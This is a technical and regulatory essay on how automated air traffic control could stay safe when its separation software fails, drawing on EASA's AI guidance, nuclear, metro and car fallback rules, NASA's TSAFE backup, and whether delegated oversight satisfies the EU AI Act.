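EASA's response is a process it calls learning assurance. Developers must show, with a suitable level of confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new data and under disturbance. EASA added this to existing software development rules because those rules have no steps for checking data or training.

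The developer first defines the model's operational design domain, then shows that the data cover it completely and in realistic proportions. After training, the developer tests the model on separate data and estimates how much worse it could do on cases it has never seen. Finally, the developer checks that the version installed in the working system behaves like the one that passed the tests. Engineers must also record how the model performs in service. If parts of the model remain too opaque to verify, EASA expects other safeguards to deal with the remaining risk.

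This evidence covers good practice and measured performance, but it doesn't establish a failure rate of one in a hundred million hours. EASA effectively concedes this in its guidance, which limits where developers can use machine learning. Air traffic software has four assurance levels, of which Level 1 is the strictest. At first, the agency will accept no machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and will accept models trained on unlabelled data only at Level 4. Software that separates aircraft when people cannot dependably step in would presumably belong at Level 1 or 2.

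The industry's own draft standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), went slightly further. In August 2025 it covered air traffic software up to assurance Level 2, but only for models that finish learning before they enter service. It excluded human factors, so a developer could follow it fully without examining whether anyone could recover from the model's failures.

On 10 November 2025 EASA began turning its guidance into rules with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers EASA's AI Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to each field of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it is limiting how critical AI systems can be at first. It also bars them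 from learning while in operation, so developers have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change. Operators watch for a decline in performance.

The ban on learning in service matters for testing because hours of experience count only towards the version that accumulated them. Frequent retraining causes a milder form of the same problem. A centre that installed a new model every year could never collect more than a year of evidence on any one model, unless it could show that results from earlier models still applied.

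The European pilots' association, ECA, told Halldale that AI should meet the same standards as any other aviation system. That is a reasonable demand, though neither AI nor conventional software has a proven failure rate.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. Regulators cannot avoid this question with Level 3 AI, which includes the equivalent of the Master Plan's Level 4. In June EASA (2026) released its first draft guidance on Level 3, including operations where the human is remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August.

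Until the limits change, developers can use machine learning around the critical function more easily than inside it. A model could predict how fast an aircraft will climb, while conventional software keeps aircraft far enough apart to allow for a bad prediction. Littlewood and Strigini recommended the same approach for complex software in general. Since nobody can demonstrate extreme reliability in advance, they suggested designing the surrounding system to be safe without it.

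## How reactors, trains and driverless cars reach safety without human rescue

Nuclear engineers, metro builders and carmakers have all had to design around the risk that a person who suddenly has to take over may be too slow or do the wrong thing. The solutions for reactors and metros have been in use for decades. Each industry's solution relies on some feature of that industry that air traffic control may not share.

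### Reactors that need nobody for half an hour

In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If pressure, temperature or another measurement goes outside its limits, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets. The rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. A power cut has the same effect. Several separate channels take each measurement, and commonly two out of four must agree before the rods drop, so one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. Britain's Sizewell B has a second shutdown system that contains no software, in case the computers in the first share a fault.

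After the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel continues to produce heat, at 6 or 7% of full power just after shutdown and about 0.5% a day later. In a reactor that normally produces 3,400 megawatts of heat, that is more than 200 megawatts at first and about 17 the next day. Cooling therefore has to continue, and operators may have to act to maintain it.

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), limits how soon after a fault a safety case can rely on operators. If a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes, the safety systems should start automatically and have enough capacity, such as stored cooling water, to work unaided for that long. Engineers call this giving operators no credit for the first half hour. In the formula from the previous section, it means setting recoverability to zero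 for that period.

Operators can still start a safety system early or try to repair one that hasn't worked, but they shouldn't be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically. The operators misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut the flow within minutes, and part of the core melted.

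ONR explains the half hour as a design principle, based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms at once. The figure doesn't come from measurements of how long operators need.

Suppose operators have to start a pump by hand, and analysts estimate that they need 12 minutes to understand the fault and 8 to start the pump. In the safety case, the analysts have to assume that the operators start work on the pump at 30 minutes and finish at 38, so the plant must stay safe without the pump for at least 38 minutes. The 18 minutes beyond the estimated 20 are a margin for a slow or confused crew. If the diagnosis alone took 45 minutes, the analysts would have to assume that work on the pump starts at 45 minutes.

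Regulators disagree about when the 30 minutes start. ONR counts from when operators receive an indication that a safety system is needed. WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators, counts from the event that caused the trouble. The two are usually close together, but if a fault went unannounced for 20 minutes, WENRA's wording might leave operators only 10 minutes before they had to act, while ONR's would still give them 30. ONR's choice is therefore better for silent failures.

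The 30-minute assumption also isn't universal. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. ONR accepts less time for tasks that are easy enough, such as that of a crane driver who is already in control of the load, can recognise the few possible faults and always responds by stopping. Existing plants can also justify earlier actions case by case. For severe accidents, ONR allows realistic estimates instead of the 30-minute assumption, but wants inspectors to treat claims of quick human action with considerable caution. If the owner can't support a safety case's claims about operators, they should change the design or how the plant operates.

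Newer reactors extend the half hour to days with passive cooling, which relies on gravity, evaporation and the natural circulation of warm water instead of powered pumps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for such designs is 72 hours without operator action or outside help. In Westinghouse's AP1000, water from a tank above the reactor building's steel shell runs down the outside and carries away heat, but someone has to top up the tank after three days. NuScale's small reactors sit in a pool of water designed to keep them cool indefinitely without power, extra water or operators.

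Passive systems can still fail. Valves usually have to open to start the flow, and the forces that drive the water are weak, so trapped gas or a partial blockage matters more than with a strong pump. A reactor also still needs cooling after it shuts down. At Fukushima, an older plant, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the 2011 earthquake struck, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the backup power supplies, and three cores melted.

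### Trains that stop and wait

Railways use a scale called the grades of automation (GoA). In grade 0, the driver operates the train by sight without automatic protection. The table shows the usual division of work in the other four grades.

| Grade | Starts and stops the train | Closes the doors | Handles disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 1 | Driver, with automatic protection against overspeeding and passing signals | Driver | Driver |
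| GoA 2 | Automation | Driver | Driver |
| GoA 3 | Automation | Attendant on board | Attendant on board |
| GoA 4 | Automation | Automation | Automation, with staff elsewhere |

At GoA 4, trains can run with no staff on board. Lille opened such a metro in 1983, and Copenhagen and Dubai later did the same. Designers had to find other ways to keep the track clear as well as control the train without a driver, so these lines usually have fenced tracks, and many have platform doors or sensors that detect a person on the rails.

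A train's main protection is that it can stop. Air pressure or an electrical circuit holds the emergency brakes off, so a burst pipe or broken wire applies them. The signalling system permits each train to travel only as far as a certain point, and the train brakes before reaching it unless it receives further permission. A train slowing from 80 km/h by 1.2 metres per second every second stops in less than 20 seconds.

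When a train stops, the trains behind it stop too. On a line with a train every 90 seconds, a breakdown that blocks the track for 20 minutes holds up about 13 others. The delay is bad, but nobody has to act before a deadline to prevent collisions, because the signalling keeps each train a safe distance from the next.

People then have to deal with the stranded train. Control room staff typically check its cameras, speak to passengers over the intercom and try to restart the train remotely. If that doesn't work, they send someone who can drive it manually from a control panel, such as one of the stewards who travel around Copenhagen's metro network. Another train may be able to push the broken one to a station. Evacuation along the track is normally the last choice, because controllers first have to stop other trains and cut the power to the rails, and staff have to guide passengers out.

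A stopped train gets less safe with time. In March 2018, ice stranded several trains near Lewisham in London, and passengers eventually climbed down onto tracks where the power was still on. Those trains had drivers, so having staff on board did not prevent this. Stopping can also be the wrong response from the start. If a train catches fire in a tunnel, metro operators generally want it to continue to the next station, where passengers can get out and firefighters can reach it.

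The most serious weakness is that the automatic system may not register that a train should stop. In Washington in June 2009, a faulty track circuit failed to detect a stationary metro train. Its wrong output looked normal, like the swapped callsigns, so the system let the next train approach at speed. The driver saw the train ahead and used the emergency brake, but too late, and nine people died. The brakes worked, and more fail-safe brakes would not have prevented the crash.

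### The line between Level 3 and Level 4 cars

The standard scale for cars is J3016, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which is still the current edition. The scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and from Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on.

A Level 3 system needs a person who is ready to take over when it asks. At Level 4, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from Britain's standards body, BSI, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't be completed. The cause might be a breakdown, a fault in the automation, or a person who fails to respond. Level 4 systems work only within an operational design domain, such as one city in reasonable weather, while Level 5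 has no such limit.

The numbers for automation levels in aviation and driving are easy to confuse. The European Master Plan's Level 4 relies on a safeguarder when the automation nears its limits, so its fallback resembles that of a Level 3 car.

Regulators have made Level 3 cars less dependent on their drivers than SAE's definition requires. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on roads that have a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The version in force since January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) describes a later supplement, which mainly restricts when these cars can change lanes.

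Under the regulation, the car must check that the driver is still available to take over. It must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, from the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it must issue a transition demand, a request to take over. It also issues one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

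If the car meets roadworks, bad weather or a fault, the sequence is as follows:

- **0 seconds.** The car issues the transition demand as soon as it detects the problem. It shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, and cuts off any film or game on its screens. It also keeps driving.
- **4 seconds at the latest.** The warning becomes stronger and includes a physical signal, such as vibration or a tug of the brakes.
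- **10 seconds at the earliest.** If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally by no more than 4 metres per second every second.

Before a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car must issue a takeover request to the driver early enough that it could still stop before reaching the event. After a severe failure, it can start the stopping manoeuvre immediately.

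A car that signalled the driver to take over at 130 km/h and kept its speed for the full 10 seconds would travel about 360 metres, then need another 9 seconds and 160 metres to stop. It therefore has to keep steering, braking and monitoring the road for about 19 seconds after the signal, possibly with a faulty part. Stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, so a manufacturer can allow speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

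### How quickly drivers take over

Most drivers in experiments take over from an automated car in much less than 10 seconds. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with averages for different experimental conditions ranging from under 1 second to nearly 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, and less time if the situation was urgent.

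Drivers take longer to resume control when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for those who had only been watching and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, so a few drivers would have been too slow to prevent the minimum risk manoeuvre from starting.

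These times usually end when the driver first steers, brakes or takes the wheel. Recovery takes longer, and Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Gold and colleagues (2013) compared drivers warned 5 and 7 seconds before a hazard, and found that those warned 5 seconds before reacted sooner but generally worse.

Under Regulation 157, the car makes a controlled stop if the driver doesn't respond to its demand to take over. A driver who responds quickly and badly is more of a problem, because the response cancels that stop. As a partial safeguard, if the driver responds just by taking hold of the wheel, the car hands over only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example, that they are looking at the road. This check can't confirm that the driver has understood what is happening.

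### Rules for cars with nobody to ask

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle standards forum had approved a general regulation for automated driving. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July (United Nations, 2026), so it can't be in force before the end of January 2027.

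The draft covers features that rely on a person as fallback and features that don't. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes a clarification to correct the suggestion that the two kinds face different standards for stopping. Both would have to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists possible end states, including stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. Some of these are much safer than others, so a requirement that the car stop does not guarantee much safety by itself.

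China similarly requires a Level 3 car to reach a minimal risk condition if the driver fails to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the country's mandatory standard. The standard applies to new types of car from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

The EU has allowed fully automated vehicles since 2022, but only up to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. If the car detects damage or misuse, it must go straight to its minimal risk condition. The European Commission started with parking because the technology and the rules on steering and braking were ready, but a car park is also about the easiest place to stop safely.

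### What has to keep working after the stop

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a failure puts it into a safe state, as when a broken wire applies a train's brakes. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential function after a failure, which is necessary when stopping is not safe. Reactors, trains and driverless cars combine both approaches. Their designs give people time to act, as the reactor rule does, or make human action unnecessary, as passive cooling does, and they stop whatever can be stopped safely. In all three industries, something still has to keep working after a failure, but for different lengths of time.

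| Operation | What stops | What has to continue | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | The chain reaction | Cooling | At least 30 minutes without operators, or 72 hours in many passive designs |
| Driverless metro | The train | Protection from other trains, air and communication | Until staff restart or empty the train |
| Car under Regulation 157 | The car | Steering, braking and sensing | About 19 seconds at top speed |
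| Air traffic control | New departures | Separation of every aircraft in flight | Until the last one lands |

Air traffic control can stop more aircraft from entering its airspace, but it cannot stop those already flying. On 11 September 2001, the US authorities ordered every aircraft over the country to land. Controllers took about two and a half hours to land roughly 4,500 aircraft, with their radar, radios and software all working. A failed system would have to keep aircraft safely apart for a similar period with less equipment.

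The reactor is therefore a better comparison than the car. It shuts down quickly, but the danger continues for hours, and designers accept that people won't be much help at first. A similar rule for air traffic control would require all aircraft to stay safely separated for a fixed period after a failure without any action by a controller. Erzberger's design keeps paths clear for 5 to 10 minutes, at most a third of the half hour in the nuclear rule.

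Extending those paths to 30 minutes would be hard. An airliner at 480 knots covers 240 nautical miles in that time and may cross several sectors. Its path depends on winds that forecasters get slightly wrong and storms that its crew may decide to avoid. A reactor's water supply is easier to extend, because engineers can calculate how long the water will last and build a bigger tank. If only one sector failed, though, its aircraft might need clear paths for only the 15 minutes or so they take to leave, provided the neighbouring sectors could accept them.

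The Master Plan's Level 4 safeguarder has a harder task than the crane driver, so a shorter period would be hard to defend. Unlike a controller separating traffic by hand, the safeguarder is not already in control, and may receive an unclear signal about a problem that involves dozens of aircraft and has no single correct response. By ONR's reasoning, the safeguarder should get more time than the crane driver, and probably no credit in the first few minutes.

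The number of aircraft is another difficulty. A reactor crew looks after one plant. A software error can affect a whole fleet of driverless cars, but each car can usually stop without knowing what the others are doing, even if the stopped cars block city streets, as Waymo's taxis did in San Francisco. An aircraft that turns or descends to escape one conflict may create another, so a fallback that handles each aircraft separately could make the situation worse.

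Two features of the car rules would transfer more easily. A car under Regulation 157 keeps checking that its driver is available and has a defined response if the driver doesn't respond, whereas the Master Plan has neither for its safeguarder. The regulation also ties the permitted speed to the fallback, limiting a car to 60 km/h if it can't change lanes during its emergency stop. Aviation regulators could treat traffic density in the same way, letting a sector accept more aircraft than its controllers can separate by hand only if some other fallback had been shown to keep all of them apart until they left the sector or landed.

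## Fallbacks for air traffic control when no controller can take over

If controllers can't recover in time, something else has to keep the aircraft apart until there are few enough for people to handle, or none at all. *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, a literature review by Edwards and Lee from NASA's Ames Research Center, adopts a definition of graceful degradation under which a failing system has to stay as safe as required "while and until demand is reduced" to what its remaining parts can handle. The review also cites a rule that automation "must not cease operating under conditions that exceed human performance". An autopilot breaks this rule if it disconnects because its programming doesn't cover the situation, leaving a surprised crew with an aircraft they may not be able to control.

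No centre has handed separation of aircraft over to software yet, so none has a complete fallback for when that software fails. One of the most detailed designs is Erzberger's Advanced Airspace Concept at NASA, in which software keeps each aircraft on a path that stays clear of the others for several minutes.

### From the failure to the restart

Suppose the software separating traffic in a busy sector stops at minute 0. The sector contains 45 aircraft, each takes 15 minutes to cross it, and three enter and three leave every minute. With these illustrative figures, the fallback would have to work roughly as follows.

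| Time after the failure | What has to happen | What could do it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 seconds | Detect the failure | A monitor separate from the main software |
| 0 to 5 minutes | Keep the aircraft apart | Paths already checked for conflicts, and a simpler separation system |
| 1 to 3 minutes | Stop new traffic | Automatic messages to neighbouring sectors and airports |
| 5 to 18 minutes | Empty the sector | The simpler separation system, while neighbours accept the aircraft |
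| 18 minutes to several hours | Reroute or land flights that can't continue | Neighbouring centres, flow managers and airports |
| Afterwards | Restart the main software | Engineers, with the backup still running |

Detecting that the software has stopped completely is fairly easy. The radar tracks in Erzberger's design refresh about every 12 seconds, so a monitor that waited for two missed updates would raise the alarm after 24 seconds. The monitor would not detect a fault if the software kept running but produced wrong paths. *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, a later paper on the same concept, offers another sign. If a conflict is first detected less than two minutes before a loss of separation, the main system has probably failed to do its job. An aircraft that suddenly leaves its path can also cause such a conflict, but several such conflicts in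 quick succession would be a good reason to switch to the backup.

Stopping new traffic takes longer because an aircraft about to cross the boundary can't wait there. If the neighbouring sectors need three minutes to turn flights away or put them in holding patterns, nine more aircraft enter after the failure. The sector still has 39 aircraft at minute 5 and 24 at minute 10, and is empty at minute 18.

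Every minute saved here makes the backup's task easier. At the conflict rate assumed earlier for a sector with 45 aircraft, about four conflicts would arise between minute 5 and minute 18. There would be two if the inflow stopped immediately, and about ten if the existing paths became unreliable at minute 0.

### Paths that stay clear

The trajectory server, the main software in the Advanced Airspace Concept, normally searches for paths that are free of conflict for 10 to 20 minutes. In complicated traffic it may occasionally find only paths that are clear for 5 minutes, which Erzberger considers close to the minimum acceptable. After a failure, crews continue on the last path they accepted, so nobody has to send them anything during the first few minutes. This is the simplest part of the fallback, and the only part that works if every computer and radio on the ground has failed.

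But some paths are too imprecise to rely on. Controllers often let a crew choose when to begin a descent, provided the aircraft crosses a certain point at a certain altitude. The start can vary by up to five minutes, which is the length of the shortest clear period. A computer can protect the whole range of possible descents, but a crowded sector may not have enough airspace for this. Erzberger proposes eventually requiring aircraft to follow paths specified in time as well as space, which would remove much of the uncertainty but require better equipment on board.

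Gariel and Feron point out that departures already have a small version of this fallback. Before take-off, a crew receives a complete path that it can safely follow even if all communication fails. Doing this for cruising traffic is much harder because the paths of dozens of aircraft must stay compatible with one another.

### A second separation system

When the clear paths run out, Erzberger's design relies on a backup called the Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment (TSAFE) to find and resolve new conflicts. The trajectory server would probably need more than a million lines of code, too many to verify rigorously. TSAFE would need about 20,000, because it checks only the next three or four minutes and doesn't optimize for fuel or schedule. It would run on separate computers and share no software with the trajectory server.

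TSAFE makes two forecasts for each aircraft. One assumes that the aircraft keeps its present speed and direction, and the other that it follows its flight plan. For each pair of aircraft, TSAFE compares all four combinations of these forecasts, so it can find a conflict between an aircraft that is following its plan and one that has deviated from it. It also looks for cases where an aircraft would immediately come too close to another if it failed to level off or finish a turn as instructed. When Erzberger replayed recordings of real losses of separation, TSAFE predicted them earlier than the existing conflict alert and missed fewer, but had a somewhat higher rate of false alerts.

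TSAFE usually resolves a conflict by sending one aircraft an instruction to climb or descend to a certain altitude, or to turn to a certain heading. The new course is clear for only about four minutes and doesn't lead back to the original route. In normal operation, TSAFE holds the instruction until one or two minutes before the loss of separation, to give the trajectory server time to find a better solution. There would be little reason to wait once the trajectory server is known to have failed.

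TSAFE can renew its instructions for as long as the outage lasts, but each one takes aircraft further from their planned routes. After 20 minutes, some might be heading towards a storm or into another country's airspace. TSAFE can therefore help empty a sector safely, but it is poorly suited to running one for several hours.

### What the safety analyses found

Thipphavong's *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept* estimates how safe this arrangement would be. The simulation starts with encounters in which two aircraft would pass within a few hundred feet of each other if nothing intervened. It then checks each protection in turn: whether the ground can locate both aircraft, whether the trajectory server or TSAFE solves the conflict, whether TCAS works and whether the pilots see each other in time.

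About one encounter in 100 million ended in a collision, or one every 246 years. An earlier, slower simulation gave one every 281 years.

About 93% of the collision risk came from a single sequence of events:

**P(collision by this route) = P(aircraft not located) × P(TCAS and pilots fail, given that) × P(collision, given both)**

TSAFE can't help when the ground can't locate an aircraft, because neither TSAFE nor the trajectory server has the aircraft's position. Even a perfect TSAFE would have reduced the risk of collision by only about 7%, so better data would improve safety far more than better backup software.

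The weak point is the transponder, the device on each aircraft that answers radar signals and broadcasts data. Ground systems use it to locate the aircraft, TSAFE uses it to send instructions, and TCAS uses it to detect other aircraft. When Thipphavong made transponder failures a hundred times more likely in the model, the average time between collisions dropped from 246 years to 10. The model may overstate this effect because it leaves out the ordinary radar echo from an aircraft whose transponder has failed.

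It is probably too optimistic in other respects. It assumes that components fail independently, that crews carry out every instruction correctly, and that monitors have caught any component failure from more than eight minutes before the encounter. It therefore counts only later failures, which excludes a fault that nobody has noticed for a week.

The effect of missed conflicts shows how heavily the model's result depends on assuming that the software's checks fail independently. Missed conflicts caused only about 6% of the risk, but raising the chance of missing one by 20% cut the time between collisions to 101 years. The likely explanation is that the software checks every 30 seconds, or 16 times in eight minutes, and the model treats each check as a new chance to catch the conflict. If all 16 have to fail, a 20% increase in each check's chance of failure multiplies the combined chance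 by 1.2¹⁶, or about 18. Real software that misses a conflict because it has the wrong altitude for an aircraft would probably miss it every time, so the 15 repeated checks would add almost nothing.

The simulation also treats encounters separately, so it provides little evidence about an outage that affects a whole sector at once. An earlier study did include interruptions of the ground system. According to Erzberger, it found that traffic could continue through them with a low risk of collision because of the long clear paths, though a definite figure would require further development and testing. That study used a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of individual failures. Harkleroad (2013) warns that engineers can't simply extend fault trees from fairly self-contained systems to large interconnected ones.

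Fleming (2015) sees the lack of effective tools as the main barrier to analysing the safety of such concepts early in development, and proposes a method that searches for hazardous scenarios and undocumented assumptions. Such a search would probably be more useful than a more precise estimate of the years between collisions for a backup whose safety depends heavily on what its designers assumed to be independent.

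### TCAS as the last barrier

TCAS would still work if every ground system failed, but it can only resolve conflicts between individual pairs of aircraft. In a crowded sector, a climb or descent to avoid one aircraft may bring a plane close to a third.

TCAS is also not fully independent of TSAFE, even though TSAFE runs on separate computers on the ground. Both rely on the aircraft's transponder and the cockpit speaker. Thipphavong gives the rest of the TCAS equipment about a 10% chance of failing on each aircraft and assumes that pilots then fail to see and avoid the other aircraft 30% of the time.

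Both systems give spoken instructions, so a crew could hear an instruction to descend from TSAFE and one to climb from TCAS. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen heard the same conflict between the controller and TCAS. The rule that pilots follow TCAS would resolve the conflict if every crew obeyed it. A safer design would also stop TSAFE from sending altitude instructions to an aircraft once TCAS has issued one.

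### When neighbouring centres take the traffic

The sector can empty only if somebody accepts the aircraft that leave it. Neighbouring sectors would have accepted most of them anyway, but now they also have to handle the flights they can't send into it. In the example, from minute 3, three flights a minute would need to hold, turn back or take another route, for a total of 51 by minute 20. A neighbouring sector already close to its limit could soon need a fallback too.

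On 25 September 2007, a communication failure at the Memphis centre cut off many of its telephone lines, its radios and its radar coverage for two hours. According to Gariel and Feron, about 200 aircraft were in its airspace at the time. Surrounding centres had to handle those flights, and controllers reportedly used personal mobile phones to coordinate. In September 2014, a fire closed the Chicago centre for 17 days. Controllers at neighbouring centres took over its airspace, but airlines cancelled roughly 2,000 flights on the first day, and capacity took days to get close to normal.

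Controllers in both cases knew how to separate traffic by hand. A centre in 2045 might have neighbours whose controllers supervise the same software and have as little practice as its own. To take over its airspace, the neighbours would need working automation that could cover the extra area, and radar and radio coverage there. The Master Plan's idea of licensing controllers for a system instead of particular sectors could help, since a controller licensed only for local sectors can't legally take over someone else's. But if all the centres use the same software, one bad input could stop all of them, as one flight plan stopped both British computers.

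### Landing the aircraft and starting again

If a failure affects a whole region, some pilots have to land at airports they hadn't planned to use. If 200 aircraft need to land and the available runways can take two a minute, the last one lands after 100 minutes. Airliners normally carry enough fuel to arrive with at least 30 minutes in reserve, so an aircraft close to its destination may be unable to wait that long, while one that has just set out across a continent can hold for hours.

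Alvarez, Brittain and Young (2024), in *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management*, study this kind of decision for air taxis. They divide the task into planning possible responses in advance, choosing one and carrying it out. One of their systems uses fixed rules to compare the energy left in the battery with the energy needed to finish the flight. It diverts to another landing site if there isn't enough energy or if the route or destination has become hazardous. The same test could put airliners in order, but the backup would need to know how much fuel each one has, which controllers today usually find out by asking the crew.

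This is also the stage where people can contribute most. Someone has to decide whether a flight with a sick passenger goes first, or whether an airport with one free runway can accept thirty more aircraft. These decisions can usually wait a few minutes, unlike decisions about keeping two converging aircraft apart.

Before restarting the trajectory server, engineers have to remove whatever caused the failure, or it may stop again at the same input. Its stored paths are also out of date, because TSAFE has sent aircraft off their routes. A cautious restart would let the trajectory server plan the remaining traffic without sending instructions, while TSAFE kept control and engineers compared the two. The centre could then return one area at a time to the trajectory server, starting with little traffic. The centre would also need a rule against switching back and forth, since a trajectory server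 that kept failing and recovering could repeatedly reverse the instructions TSAFE had just given. Erzberger calls the rules for switching between the systems a crucial design issue and leaves them for later work.

### EASA's remote and delegated oversight

European regulators are now considering who would oversee such a system. On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, its first draft guidance on Level 3, where the person overseeing the system may be remote or absent. The paper also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge.

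*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, describes two new forms of oversight. Under remote oversight, which fits Level 3A, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, which fits Level 3B, the job reportedly goes to an independent "operational oversight system" that emulates a watchful human. The essay reports that EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI.

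EASA had been moving in this direction for some time. *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a 2024 presentation by Soudain, the head of the agency's AI programme, paired Level 3A with human supervision and Level 3B with measures to reduce the risks of "unsupervised automation". It placed fully autonomous AI beyond these levels, with a question mark, as future work if Article 14 allowed it.

None of this is binding yet. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period for EASA's first proposed AI rules, which cover Levels 1 and 2, closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet published its responses in September. Binding rules for Level 3 would come later.

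TSAFE could do part of an oversight system's job. It checks the main software's results without sharing its code, and it can act when those results are unsafe. But a watchful controller might notice problems other than unsafe distances, such as a pilot who sounds confused, or software that keeps sending flights towards a storm that is growing faster than forecast. An oversight system that could do all this would be complex, possibly as complex as the software it oversees, and would lose TSAFE's main advantage, its simplicity. A regulator could reasonably accept a simple overseer for a narrow task such as separation, but should be much more sceptical of one meant to replace a person's general judgement.

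### Whether delegated oversight meets Article 14

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. Those responsible must be able to understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies, override its output and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". Oversight measures should suit the system's risk, degree of autonomy and context of use.

On a plain reading, delegated oversight alone doesn't meet this requirement. A computer is not a natural person, however well it imitates one.

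One argument on the other side is that Article 14 exists to prevent or reduce harm, and an independent computer may do this better than a person who can't keep up. Another is that Article 14 doesn't bind air traffic control directly. Instead, the AI Act's Article 108 changes EU aviation law so that lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write detailed rules for AI safety components. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which outlines its rulemaking task, gives this as one reason for the new rules. "Taking into account" leaves some room to adapt a requirement to aviation, though it would be hard to justify removing people from human oversight.

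A more defensible arrangement would keep a named person in charge of the oversight system. That person could monitor both systems, close the airspace and order the switch to the backup, without having to separate aircraft. The oversight system would deal with dangers that develop too fast for a person to handle.

Article 14's requirement for a safe halt is also hard to meet, because aircraft keep flying after someone stops the separation software. A stop button could satisfy the requirement only if pressing it started a fallback that had been shown to work on its own. A centre would therefore need most of the arrangements in the table before human oversight of its automation meant much.

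### What a person can do after an alert

Remote oversight at Level 3A fits the wording of Article 14 better because a person is responsible. Whether that person can oversee the system effectively depends on what they have to do after the alert.

Edwards and Lee note that a controller who has been out of the loop needs time to build a picture of the traffic, find the problems and make a plan. Even a four-second look at each of 45 aircraft takes three minutes, which leaves no time to consider how any two of them might interact. The first conflict could be over by then. Experiments on takeovers give little reason to expect people can skip this step, and a remote person called from other work might be slower still.

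Managing the fallback requires much less awareness than separating the traffic. The person has to know whether the backup is running, whether new traffic has stopped, how many aircraft remain and which of them have an urgent problem. One screen could show all this, and a few minutes' delay would rarely be dangerous. Level 3A therefore looks workable if the person alerted has to manage an emergency that machines have already contained, but unrealistic if that person has to separate the traffic.

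EASA has told other aviation authorities that a workable human role includes alerting, override and recovery. It also suggests that they ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. A person who manages only the fallback shouldn't be responsible for a loss of separation in the first five minutes, because they would have no way to prevent it. The organisations that built, approved and operated the system would have to be responsible for that period.

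### Objections to relying on a backup

The backup may be wrong for the same reason as the main system. TSAFE has its own code, but it uses the same surveillance data. If interference with satellite navigation shifted the reported positions of twenty aircraft, both systems could calculate instructions that would be safe for those positions but might not be safe for the aircraft's actual positions.

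The best safeguard against bad data is to give the backup other ways to check it. Ground radar can measure positions without satellite navigation, and ordinary radar echoes can reveal an aircraft that isn't transmitting. TSAFE's straight-line forecasts already protect against errors in flight plans, because they ignore the plans. But if two aircraft have swapped callsigns, TSAFE could correctly detect a conflict from their positions and still send the instruction to the wrong one. Checking that the right aircraft has begun to turn would catch the mistake, but perhaps only one radar update before it was too late.

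The backup also needs its own assurance, and 20,000 lines is still a lot of code to prove correct. Erzberger gave that number as an estimate for software still under development, and a finished version might well be longer. The replays of past incidents tested whether TSAFE could detect conflicts, which is easier than solving them one after another while the main system is down. Even so, assessors have a realistic chance of checking every part of a small program with one task, which they don't have with a million lines.

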